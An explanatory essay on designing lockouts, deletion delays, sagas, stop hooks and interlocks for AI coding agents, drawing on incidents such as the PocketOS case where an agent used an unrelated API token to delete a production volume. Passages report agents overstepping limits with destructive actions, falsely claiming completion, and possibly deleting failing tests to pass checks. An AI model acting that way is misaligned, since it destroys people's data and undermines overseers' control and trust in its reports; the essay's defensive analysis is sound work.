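Anthropic has tried to make limits stated in conversation, such as Lemkin's, more effective. In Claude Code's auto mode, if a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block deployments until the user lifts the restriction. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. But the reviewing model finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and the message may be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness applies in every mode.

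### Whether planning prevents wrong edits

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether a planning phase reduces harmful or wrong edits by coding agents. The agents' makers reasonably recommend planning for complex or unclear tasks, but they haven't published a comparison of the same tasks with and without it.

The simulation system that Lei and colleagues built passed 16 of 18 test runs, three on each of six problems. The runs tested the whole system, including its step-by-step checks and memory management, so they don't show how much the approved plan contributed. They also show little about how well people review plans, because a second program played the engineer's role.

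An example from the same work suggests one way an early phase can help. Someone asked a model to simulate a cube under compression without giving its size, material or load. The model made up all three and immediately wrote a 193-line program. An agent that first had to settle the task with the engineer asked seven groups of questions instead. Such a phase would prevent errors caused by missing information, even if it were only an instruction. It would not stop an agent that understands the task from later deleting the wrong volume.

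To separate these effects, researchers could give the same model the same tasks under three conditions: no planning phase, a plan that a person approves, and an approved plan that the software enforces for destructive actions. They would need to count wrong edits and lost data as well as completed tasks. They would also need to include tasks in which the first plan turns out to be mistaken, because an enforced plan might work very well on predictable tasks but get in the way on those where developers most want an agent's help.

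## When should an operation be locked out, and when only delayed?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an API token in an unrelated file and used it to send one `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nine seconds later, the production volume was gone, and its backups appeared to be gone too.

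The agent's instructions forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked it to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The deletion affected more than that, though a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

### Whether Railway had a soft delete

A soft delete makes a resource unavailable but keeps its data for a while so that someone can restore it. Crane wrote that nothing stood between an authenticated request and total data loss. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the agent had called an old endpoint that lacked the company's "delayed delete" logic (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, 2026).

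Both descriptions are accurate. Railway already had a soft delete, but it covered only volumes that people deleted through the dashboard, not those that programs deleted through the API. A support forum thread from before the incident, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), confirms this. On 13 April a customer used the same API call to remove one of two conflicting volumes and chose the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard and that the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's own instructions, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, also described the deletion as permanent.

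Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Early reports, such as Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), treated the missing months as permanently lost. But Cooper got in touch on Sunday, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disasters, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that the API call had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Customers couldn't count on Railway recovering their data, though, as the employee who answered the customer on 13 April offered no recovery.

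Volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026). The company also delays deleting the backups, and is reviewing how it presents the different kinds of token. The delay apparently doesn't cover wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume removes all its backups. When a customer lost a database in May, the reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) offered the 48-hour grace period only if the customer had deleted the volume rather than wiped it.

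### Permanent lockouts

A delay would have let Crane reverse the deletion, while a lockout would have prevented it. The simplest lockout is to leave the operation out of the agent's interface. Railway left deletion tools out of its first Model Context Protocol server because that made destructive actions much less likely. It later relaxed the rule, judging by *Railway MCP*, a third-party listing that includes a `remove_volume` tool. Agents that manage infrastructure sometimes need to remove volumes, and the lockout blocked those deletions too.

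It also wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because the agent there sent its request directly to the API. The other permanent lockout is therefore to restrict the credential.

Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens did exist, including ones for a single project and environment, but that the token on Crane's machine covered the whole account and Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Crane seems to have been mistaken about environments, but none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to particular operations.

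That omission matters here because Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, which probably belonged to the live service. A token limited to the production environment could still have been used to delete the production volume. Restricting it to domain changes would have been safe. Keeping all production tokens off the machine where the agent worked would also have been safe, since confining the agent's own credentials to staging achieves little if the agent can read a broader token in a file there.

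Limiting an agent's environment can contain damage that lockouts and delays on specific operations miss. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a July 2026 case in which a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. All 22 tables lost their contents, and the developer could restore only part of the data from backups. A list of forbidden operations might well omit a command called `diff`, and a wait before deleting volumes wouldn't have applied, because the volume itself wasn't deleted. A credential that worked only on a test database would have limited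 the damage to test data.

Railway now also has a lockout for agents. According to its documentation, the command `railway volume files delete`, which deletes a single file, will not run if an AI agent invokes it. Yet the same command-line program can delete an entire volume, with an option to skip the confirmation. The stricter rule for files makes sense because a customer can restore a deleted volume for 48 hours, whereas Railway documents no such period for a deleted file. The lockout works only if the program recognises that its caller is an agent, and an agent that can log in to the service over SSH could presumably delete the same file with an ordinary shell command.

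A permanent lockout is a bigger burden when people often have a legitimate need for the operation. Suppose a company's agents retire 40 test volumes a day and two production volumes a month. If agents can't delete any volumes and each deletion takes a person five minutes, staff will spend 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on test volumes and 10 minutes a month on production volumes. To avoid the daily work, somebody will probably give the agent an administrator's token, which removes the lockout. It makes more sense to let agents delete test volumes and lock them out of deleting production volumes.

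In the volume service, locking agents out of `purge` causes little inconvenience because hardly anyone needs to destroy data within seven days. If someone does, perhaps because the volume contains stolen personal data, an authorised person can delete the data separately.

### Change freezes and blocks after repeated failures

Some operations are dangerous only at certain times. A change freeze blocks changes between two dates, such as while a shop handles its Christmas orders. Jason Lemkin's freeze at Replit was only an instruction, but a server can enforce a freeze by storing the dates and checking its own clock.

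A freeze also blocks good changes. A team that finds a security flaw on 20 December can't wait until January to fix it, so it needs an exception that an authorised person can grant quickly. Ordinary changes accumulate too. A team that makes 10 a day will have 140 waiting after a 14-day freeze, and if it releases them together, it will have trouble working out which one caused a new fault.

A freeze on the volume service should still permit `cancel_delete`, because cancelling a deletion restores the previous state. It should also stop `purge` from running on schedule. Otherwise, a deletion scheduled the day before the freeze would destroy the data while most of the staff are away.

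A server can also block a caller after repeated failures, as banks do with cards, typically after three wrong PINs. A thief guessing at random among 10,000 four-digit codes then has a 0.03% chance of success, whereas unlimited attempts would guarantee it. But a cardholder who has forgotten the code also gets blocked and has to contact the bank.

An agent that is refused several times may be working out the right order of steps, and usually isn't guessing a code. The agent in the earlier example made two mistakes before it scheduled a deletion correctly, so a block after two refusals would have stopped it just before it succeeded. After five or six refusals, it's more likely that the agent has misunderstood the task or is looking for a way around the guard, and a person should check. The block should apply to the agent, not the volume, or one confused agent could prevent everyone else from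 managing it.

The harness can count failures across all the tokens an agent uses. Counting them separately for each token would be a mistake. The PocketOS agent ran into a credential problem and then found a different token, for which a server would probably have had no failures on record.

### Time locks on bank vaults

In the early 1870s, American bank robbers got past good combination locks by seizing the cashier at home at night and forcing him to reveal the combination. James Sargent, a lock maker in Rochester, New York, responded with a time lock, and installed one at a bank in Morrison, Illinois, in 1874.

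A time lock is a clockwork mechanism inside a vault door. If a clerk closes the vault at six in the evening and winds the clock for 14 hours, the door stays bolted until eight the next morning, even if someone enters the correct combination. In January 1876 a gang held a cashier in Northampton, Massachusetts, captive overnight, got the combination from him and emptied the bank's vault. A time lock would have made the combination useless until after the staff and customers had arrived.

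The cashier who can open the vault can't shorten the delay, so there is no point in threatening or persuading him. Someone also set the delay in advance, when nobody was applying pressure. Like a cashier under threat, an agent that is determined to finish its task or has read a malicious instruction may have every permission it needs and still be about to do the wrong thing.

With a time lock, the bank can't open its own vault at night, even for a good reason. If the clock stopped, the vault might stay shut indefinitely, so manufacturers fitted two or three clock movements, any one of which could release the bolt.

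A timer on a trapped key holds the key until a machine has lost its stored energy, and approach locking on a railway gives a train time to stop. Those delays work even if nobody is watching, because the danger passes by itself. But delaying a mistaken deletion helps only if somebody cancels it before it takes effect, because waiting doesn't correct the mistake.

### Pending-deletion windows

A pending-deletion window is the time between a deletion request and the loss of the data, during which someone can cancel the deletion. The table compares Railway with two services that store keys and passwords for other software. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) holds encryption keys, and deleting a key makes all the data encrypted with it unreadable. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault holds keys, passwords and certificates.

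| Service | Length of the wait | Who can cancel | Who can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 7 to 30 days, chosen in the request; 30 by default | Anyone with permission to cancel key deletions | Nobody can go below 7 days, but someone who may both cancel and schedule can start again with a shorter wait |
| Azure Key Vault | 7 to 90 days, fixed when the customer creates the vault; 90 by default | Anyone with permission to recover deleted items | Anyone with permission to purge, unless the customer has turned on purge protection, after which nobody can |
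| Railway volumes | 48 hours | Workspace administrators, through an emailed link | No self-service option |

These permissions matter as much as the number of days. An agent with full access to an Azure vault that lacks purge protection can delete a key and purge it a moment later, without waiting the 90 days. With full access to KMS, an agent can reduce the default 30-day wait to seven days but no further, and an AWS administrator can write a policy that requires a longer minimum. In the volume service, an agent can't shorten the wait at all.

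AWS can also delay the deletion of the virtual disks described earlier. If a customer has set up a suitable retention rule, a deleted volume goes into a Recycle Bin and stays there until its retention period expires, according to AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin*. Without such a rule, AWS deletes the volume immediately.

A wait that nobody can shorten will sometimes be a nuisance. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer deleted a service and wanted to reinstall it, but the old volume still counted towards the account's storage limit. The customer was told that customers cannot force the deletion during the 48-hour grace period. Railway could reduce this problem by not counting volumes awaiting deletion. That would be safer than adding a button to skip the wait, because an agent might also be able to press it.

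### Telling someone in time

Railway sends workspace administrators an email with a restoration link, which helps only if a person reads it. If the notice appears only in the tool's result, or in an inbox the agent manages, the only reader may be the agent that made the mistake, and it has no reason to cancel a deletion it judged correct.

Even people can misunderstand an unclear notice. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, tried five times to remove an old volume. Each time the software reported success, but the volume stayed on the list. Meirelon concluded that the deletions had failed, when the volume was already waiting out its 48 hours. As meirelon pointed out, the message "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" would have ended the confusion at the first attempt. An agent would be at least as likely to repeat the call, and it might tell its user that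 the data were gone when there was still time to save them.

Making the resource unusable during the wait also alerts people. A volume awaiting deletion on Railway is "effectively frozen", according to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, and a KMS key can't encrypt or decrypt anything while its deletion is pending. If the deletion was a mistake, the software that depends on the resource soon fails and somebody investigates. Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the PocketOS deletion. With a 48-hour window and the emailed link, he could probably have restored the volume the same afternoon.

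Software rarely uses old archives, so freezing one may alert nobody for months. Its owner must then rely on the notice, and one notice may not be enough. In an older Railway thread, *Deleted data* (willykleitinho), the owner of two volumes had known their deletion date but forgot it. An employee confirmed that the cutoff was final. A reminder on the last day might have saved the data.

### How long is long enough?

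Let *q* be the chance that someone notices a mistaken deletion on any given day, if nobody has noticed it before. Assuming that anyone who notices also cancels it, the share of mistaken deletions that go through after *n* days is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If people notice half of the remaining mistakes each day, *q* = 1/2, and (1/2)⁷ = 1/128 of the mistakes are still unnoticed after seven days. After Railway's two-day wait, a quarter are. If nobody is told and nothing visibly breaks, *q* = 0 and every mistake goes through, however long the wait.

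| Chance of noticing per day | Lost after 2 days | Lost after 7 days | Lost after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.8% | About 1 in a billion |
| 10% | 81% | 48% | 4% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figure of one in a billion is too optimistic, because *q* varies between volumes. Suppose people notice half the remaining mistakes each day for 95% of volumes, but nobody looks at the other 5%. The share lost after seven days is then 0.05 + 0.95/128, or about 5.7%. Extending the wait to 30 days reduces it only to 5.0%. The company would do better to find an owner for each neglected volume and send that person the notice.

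Weekends also affect how long a delay should be. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have ended on Sunday afternoon. PocketOS would have noticed on Saturday, when customers came to collect cars, but a company that closes at weekends could have lost its data before anyone returned to work. A seven-day wait always includes five weekdays. If people notice half of the remaining mistakes each weekday and none at the weekend, 1 in 32 goes unnoticed.

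### Delay or lockout

The choice between a lockout and a delay depends on figures like those in this invented example. Suppose agents request 1,000 deletions, 10 of which are mistakes that would each cost $100,000. Under the lockout, agents can't delete anything, and a person reviews each request at a cost of $10 in staff time and catches 9 of the 10 mistakes. Under the delay, each deletion waits seven days at a cost of $2 in storage.

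| Chance of noticing per day | Delay only | Lockout with review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | $110,000 | $13,000 |
| 10% | $480,000 | $110,000 | $60,000 |
| 0% | $1,002,000 | $110,000 | $112,000 |

If people notice mistakes quickly, a delay is much cheaper than a review, and adding a review costs more than it saves. If they notice slowly, both the delay and the review are worth having. If they never notice, the delay only adds to the storage bill. The delay helps only if the data remain recoverable throughout, so any backup the company relies on has to survive the wait too.

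The comparison assumes that the harm comes at the end of the wait. An email does its harm when it arrives, and nobody can take back published medical records. For these operations, the delay has to come before anything is sent or published. Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it. This is long enough for someone who has just spotted a wrong address, but not for someone whose agent sent the message while they were in a meeting. If an hour's delay would make the message useless, a lockout that holds until a person approves the message is the better choice.

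In an emergency, a delay can itself do harm. If a criminal has stolen an encryption key, the company can't let it keep working for seven days. KMS therefore separates disabling a key from deleting it. An administrator can disable a key at once and enable it again later if that was a mistake, but deleting the key always takes at least seven days. An agent could reasonably have permission to disable keys on its own, because the worst result is an interruption that someone can reverse.

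## How can a system stop an agent from leaving a job half done?

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost a live database while cleaning up after a job that he had stopped halfway. Grigorev, who runs the free online course site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS. The agent advised him to give the new site its own Terraform project, but to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the project that managed his course platform.

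In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev writes that the trouble began when he switched computers. Terraform's state file, its record of what exists, was still on the old one, so Terraform planned to create everything again. He recalled in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he expected five or six new resources and saw a hundred. The agent was already creating them because he had turned off its permission checks. He cancelled the run, but by then it had created some duplicates.

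Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked it and replaced the new state file with the one that described the course platform. The agent then had trouble deleting some resources individually and proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. He thought the file listed only duplicates, so he let the command run. It destroyed the servers, the network and a database holding two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared with the database. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

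Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the database was lost later, during the clean-up. After the cancelled run, the new state file should have listed only the resources that needed deleting, so the same `terraform destroy` would probably have been safe at that point. But nothing stopped the agent from overwriting that file, which was the record of the unfinished job.

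Grigorev now keeps the state file in shared storage and backups outside Terraform, and he runs every destructive command himself. Each night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data. These sensible precautions mostly limit what a bad clean-up can destroy. A lock-in would have kept the interrupted job open until someone had dealt with it. Norman's save-before-exit prompt works as a lock-in because a person is there to answer it, whereas an agent may end its run without answering.

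### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, such as "no volume is purged without a verified backup". A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as "every deletion an agent begins is eventually finished or cancelled".

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference exact. They treat a program's run as an endless sequence of states, in which a program that has ended repeats its last state for ever. Let σ be a complete run, σᵢ its first *i* states, α any finite beginning of a run, and β any endless continuation. A property *P* is then

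Safety: if σ breaks *P*, there is an *i* such that σᵢβ breaks *P* for every β

Liveness: for every α, there is a β such that αβ satisfies *P*

If the server purges `vol-7` without a backup, the run breaks the safety property at that moment, and no later step can undo the violation. An unfinished deletion never reaches a moment when it has definitely failed, because the agent could still finish it, however long it has been idle.

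Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the company's full requirement for retiring a volume is that the data stays safe and the job gets done, but the guards on the volume service cover only the data.

### Why refusing calls is not enough

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later. If a step would break the rule until a later step put it right, the monitor has to stop the program before the first step, because the program may never take the second. To enforce a rule that an agent must finish any job it starts, the monitor would therefore have to keep the agent from starting.

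In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action by the seller except providing the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. Refusing a single step and letting the program continue, as an API guard does, doesn't let a monitor enforce any more rules.

A deadline such as "finished within an hour" is a safety property, because an agent misses it at an identifiable moment. But a monitor can't enforce it, since stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. A monitor can enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps, but this isn't very useful. If an agent must never make a 21st call with the job unfinished, the monitor can enforce that rule by halting the agent after the 20th call, which still leaves the job unfinished.

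Monitors can enforce more rules if they can hold actions back and release them later. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives the example of a rule that if a program does anything, it must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back every action but lets the program continue as if each had succeeded, then carries them all out once the program performs the audit. If the program never performs the audit, none of the actions takes effect. The same method can enforce transactions, in which either all the steps happen or none do.

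This is harder with an agent, because it often needs the real result of one call to choose the next. A monitor also can't delay some actions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide not to send the email. The simulation agents built by Lei and colleagues avoid part of the problem by working on a temporary copy.

The monitor has another limit when jobs overlap. Suppose a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If there is only one resource, the monitor can hold back the opening until the program tries to close it. But a program with two resources might open A, open B, close A, open A again, close B, open B again, and so on. It always closes what it has opened, but at least one resource is always open, so the monitor can never safely release everything it has held back. This is a good reason to make an agent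 finish one job before it starts another.

### Refusing other work until the job is resolved

Some database tools won't start a new job while an earlier one is half done. One example is golang-migrate, which applies migrations (changes to a database's structure, such as adding a table) in a fixed order. It sets a "dirty" flag on the database before each migration. If the migration fails, the flag stays and the tool won't run any others. The tool has to set the flag first because it couldn't do so after crashing halfway.

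The flag can also block the repair. Atlas (2025), the maker of a competing tool, gives an example in which a migration fails partway. The programmer has already written a migration that reverses it, but golang-migrate will not run that either and returns "Fix and force version." According to Atlas, somebody with privileged access to the database then has to remove the new tables by hand and run `migrate force` to mark the database as clean.

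That message is risky advice for an agent. The repair requires broad access to a live database that is already in a bad condition, and the agent could skip the repair and just run `force`. Ory's documentation for a similar command, *talos migrate force*, warns that the command changes the recorded version without inspecting the database's structure, and advises taking a verified backup before running it in production. A better design would allow the reversing migration while the flag is set, and would compare the database with the claimed version before clearing the flag.

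Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers, uses finalizers to prevent an object from being removed before its clean-up is done. A finalizer is a label on the object that names a clean-up task. According to Kubernetes' *Finalizers*, a request to delete an object with these labels only marks it for deletion. The object stays in a "terminating" state until other programs have done the clean-up and removed the labels. If the object represents a rented disk, for instance, its record can't disappear while the company is still paying for the disk.

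The agent that requested the deletion can end its run without affecting the clean-up. But Kubernetes answers the request with the code 202 ("accepted"), which an agent may report as "deleted". If the clean-up program has stopped working, the object stays in the terminating state indefinitely. Administrators sometimes then remove the finalizer by hand, which may leave the disk behind with no record of it.

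### Undoing the work unless someone confirms it

A network engineer who changes a router's settings remotely can accidentally cut off their own connection and be unable to correct the mistake. The `commit confirmed` command on Juniper's routers applies the new settings but restores the old ones after ten minutes unless the engineer has finished the job by confirming the change. An engineer who has lost the connection can't confirm, so the old settings return and the router becomes reachable again.

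This avoids the limit that Schneider found, because the router takes action itself instead of just refusing requests. Like the dead man's switch on a train, it produces the safe result when no confirmation arrives, whether the agent has crashed, run out of money, or misunderstood the task and stopped.

However, a running agent that is told to apply a change and then confirm it may well send the two calls one after the other, which makes the waiting period useless. The confirmation should depend on a test, such as whether the shop's website still responds. The method also works only for changes that the system can reverse, such as a change to a router's settings. A server can't restore a purged volume, so the volume service puts its delay before the purge.

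### A saga that fails at the third step

Longer jobs often use several services, each with its own records, so a single undo command may not exist. Long database transactions pose a related problem, since one that takes hours can block everyone else who needs the same records. Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?* traces the usual solution to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, who divided the long transaction into short ones, each with a compensating transaction that reverses its effect. They called the sequence a saga.

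If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ and their compensations are C₁ to Cₙ, the saga should end in one of two ways:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Here *j* is the last step that succeeded. Suppose a company wants to move a shop's data from `vol-7` to a cheaper disk on AWS.

| Step | Action | Result | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Create `vol-9` with 100 GB of space | Succeeds | Delete `vol-9` |
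| T₂ | Attach `vol-9` to the shop's server | Succeeds | Detach `vol-9` |
| T₃ | Copy 140 GB of data from `vol-7` | Fails when the disk is full | None; the partial copy goes when `vol-9` does |

The saga therefore runs T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁. It has to compensate in reverse order because AWS will not delete a volume that is still attached to a server. At the end, `vol-9` is gone and the shop is still using `vol-7`.

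Longer jobs are more likely to be left half done. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a three-step job stops after at least one completed step in about 9% of attempts (1 − 0.95³ − 0.05). For a ten-step job, the figure is about 35%.

The compensations here are fixed before the job starts, and they use the identifier that T₁ returned. Grigorev's agent was also compensating for an interrupted job, but it had to work out which resources to delete while deleting them. A company that uses sagas should have ordinary software record each identifier as the step completes, so that the clean-up doesn't depend on a model working out the identifiers later.

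Other programs can see the effects of each step before the saga ends. A colleague's program might find `vol-9` attached to the server and save a report there, and C₁ would then delete the report. In the volume service, the guard on `schedule_delete` would prevent this loss by requiring a backup first. Exempting clean-up from the guard would avoid needless backups of the partial copy, but such a backup uses few resources, and Grigorev lost his database during a clean-up.

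Some steps have no real compensation. A company can refund a payment or apologize for a mistaken email, but the customer has still read the email. Such steps should come last in the saga, so that nothing after them can fail.

### Letting another program finish

The program that runs the saga can crash too, perhaps after T₂ succeeds but before it has recorded the success. Durable workflow engines, such as Temporal, save a job's progress outside that program so that another machine can continue from the saved record after a crash. The engine may repeat a step whose result it never received, so the steps should be idempotent.

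An agent could then make a single call, `retire_volume`, and leave the engine to make the backup, verify it and schedule the deletion. The agent can't leave the sequence half done because the engine carries out the steps. The volume service already handles `purge` this way, running it on a timer whether or not the agent still exists.

Saving progress isn't enough. According to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of existing systems, workflow engines check for evidence that each step ran and enforce the order, while LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves an agent's state but does neither. They also note that someone has to write a workflow engine's sequence in advance. That's reasonable for retiring volumes, which is much the same every time, but not for finding an unfamiliar bug. If a backup keeps failing for an unanticipated reason, the engine may retry it for days, so it needs a limit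 after which it alerts a person.

### Refusing to let the agent stop

For less predictable work, the harness can check the result when the agent tries to finish. A model normally ends its run by writing a final message without a tool call. Claude Code can run a script, called a stop hook, at that moment. If the project's tests are failing, the script can block the ending and send the model the reason, and the harness then runs the model again.

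In the volume service, the script could check the state of `vol-7` on the server and allow the agent to finish only if the state is `pending`. It should ignore the agent's report. Zhang and colleagues used the same principle in their procurement test, where a step counted as done only when the software had a valid record of it. An agent could not complete a step by saying it had finished or by repeating the record of an earlier step.

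A stop hook can keep the model running, but it can't make the model choose a useful action. The agent may write "the task is complete" repeatedly, or it may be unable to finish because the disk is damaged. A developer therefore has to limit the number of attempts and decide what happens after the last one. The agent may also get past the check improperly, for instance by deleting a failing test, so the tests should be kept where the agent can't edit them. The hook also won't run if the harness crashes.

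### How much work agents leave undone

Refusing forbidden actions does little to stop an agent from leaving a job half done. In the airline test by Zhang and colleagues, 46 of 100 runs failed even though the software refused every rule-breaking change. Some of these runs failed because the agent got a detail wrong, so the agent may have left something out in fewer than 46.

With both instructions and refusals, the same model failed only about 2% of the procurement projects, so it must rarely have skipped a step there. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that the scripted user asked for each step by name. The agent therefore didn't have to remember which steps remained, which it would have to do if it were working alone for hours.

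An agent may be more likely to finish a job if it keeps its own list of steps. Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which the agent wrote down the status of each step and saw the list again with every message. Among agents that didn't reason before replying, this worked better than showing them an accurate checklist, even though nobody verified what the agent wrote. The result reversed on PM-Bench, where the agent has to notice when a task becomes due, so the method isn't dependable enough to replace a check by the harness.

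In the procurement test, Qwen3.6-35B falsely claimed to have completed tasks because refusal messages arrived too late. A company should rule out late messages before it concludes that a model is careless or deceptive. These results come from short, simulated tasks and a few models, so they don't show how often coding agents abandon real projects.

### When a person halts the agent

Grigorev was right to cancel the run that was creating duplicates, even though this left the job half done. If a lock-in had forced the agent to finish, the agent would have created the remaining duplicates. Any lock-in must therefore prevent the agent from quitting early while still letting a person halt it.

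The harness can easily distinguish a model's final message from a person's stop command, because the two reach it by different routes. In Claude Code, stop hooks don't run when the user interrupts the agent. An instruction in the prompt such as "never stop until the job is complete" is less safe, because if the person's request to stop also arrives as text, the model has to decide which instruction to follow.

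A halt should also leave things in a safe condition, whenever it comes. The railway lever frame meets this requirement because its levers are in a permitted combination after every move. The saga nearly meets it. A halt after T₁ or T₂ leaves the company paying for an empty disk, but a halt during T₃ leaves `vol-9` with only part of the shop's data, and somebody may later mistake it for a complete copy and delete `vol-7`. To prevent this, the software can label `vol-9` as incomplete before copying starts and remove the label only after checking the copy, as a migration tool does with its dirty flag.

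It's less obvious whether a halt should start the compensations automatically. The person may have stopped the agent because it was wrong about what existed, and a clean-up based on the same mistake could do more damage than the original job. It would usually be better to freeze everything, show the person which steps are complete, and let them choose between finishing and undoing. The router's automatic return to its old settings is a reasonable exception, because the engineer agreed to it beforehand and the old settings are known to work.

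Stopping the agent also doesn't stop the programs that are finishing its work. If an agent mistakenly schedules the deletion of `vol-8` on a Monday and someone stops the agent an hour later, the scheduled job will still delete the volume the following Monday. The stop command should therefore suspend any deletions the agent has scheduled and list them for the person who issued it.

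## Does an interlock help if the agent can perform every step itself?

An agent can back up a volume, verify the copy, collect the token and schedule the deletion by itself, so a sceptic could say that the interlock only adds steps. An agent that has chosen the wrong volume makes three calls instead of one, and if it skips one, the server refuses the request and returns the name of the missing call. Any agent intent on deleting a volume will call `verify_backup` to get the token, so the token isn't evidence that anyone reconsidered the deletion. Worse, the company may believe that somebody has checked a decision that one model made alone.

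The objection is right that extra calls won't correct an agent that has misunderstood its task, unless one of the results happens to reveal the mistake. But a worker with a trapped key also performs every step alone, and the key still protects that worker because the breaker is off. The value of an interlock therefore depends on what must be true before a call can succeed, and some guards require much more than others.

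### Four ways to satisfy a guard

The weakest guard relies only on the agent's assertion. Suppose `schedule_delete` has an argument called `confirm`, and the server refuses any call in which it isn't `true`. An agent trying to delete the volume will set the argument to `true` because the schema lists it. This takes no extra work and changes nothing outside the request. The word "confirm" may prompt a model to think again, but only in the way an instruction would.

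Other guards require an action that changes something outside the agent, such as making a backup. Suppose an agent misreads the request, chooses `vol-8` instead of `vol-7`, decides that the data are worthless, and regards the backup as a formality. The guard doesn't prevent the wrong deletion, but the company can restore `vol-8` from the backup when somebody notices.

A guard can also depend on a fact that the server checks directly. An agent may have concluded that nobody has written to the volume since the backup, but the server still compares the version numbers and refuses the call if they differ. This catches a misread task only when the mistake shows up in the server's data. If `vol-8` is busy and `vol-7` is idle, a rule against deleting busy volumes will help. If both are idle, the rule allows either deletion. The agent can also change some facts easily. For example, it can satisfy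 the AWS rule by detaching the volume first.

Finally, a guard can require another party to act, for example by having the volume's owner give approval from their own account. This can stop an agent that has carried out every step correctly but on the wrong volume, if the owner notices the error.

| What satisfies the guard | Agent skips a step | Agent is wrong about the volume's state | Agent has misread the task |
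|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's assertion | At most a reminder | No help | No help |
| Action that changes the world | Forces the step | The step's effect exists anyway | Deletion goes ahead, but a backup makes it reversible |
| Fact the server reads | Refuses the call | Refuses the call | Helps only if the two volumes differ in that fact |
| Another party's act | Helps if the other party checks | Helps if the other party checks | Helps if the other party notices |

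The objection also assumes that the agent can perform every step, and in the volume service it can't. Only the clock can trigger `purge`, and after the purge the server will delete the remaining backup only if the owner has approved. An agent acting alone can take a volume out of use, but it can't destroy both copies of the data through this API. That protection disappears if the server reads the owner's approval from an argument called `owner_approved`, which the agent could set itself.

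### A confirmation that the agent records

Agent-C, which discards rule-breaking calls before they reach a tool, combines strong and weak conditions in a single rule. τ-bench's shop policy requires the agent to list the details of any consequential action and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. To represent this, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which "simply records the user's approval" in Agent-C's list of calls. In their example, the agent can cancel an order only if four conditions hold.

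| Condition | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| The agent has identified the customer | Result of a search in the shop's database |
| The order belongs to that customer | The shop's data |
| The order is still pending | The shop's data |
| The customer has approved | An earlier call to `action_confirmed` by the agent |

For the last condition, Agent-C compares the operation's name and the order number in the two calls, but it doesn't examine anything the customer wrote. An agent that forgot to ask, or that took "I may want to cancel" as a yes, could call `action_confirmed` and proceed. The policy also requires the customer to confirm the reason for cancelling, but the rule accepts any reason the agent supplies.

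Kamath and colleagues measured compliance by analysing the same list of calls, so a run with an invented approval would satisfy this rule and could still count towards Agent-C's score of 100%. The customer in these tests was also a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it was the agent too, the same model played both the agent seeking confirmation and the customer giving it.

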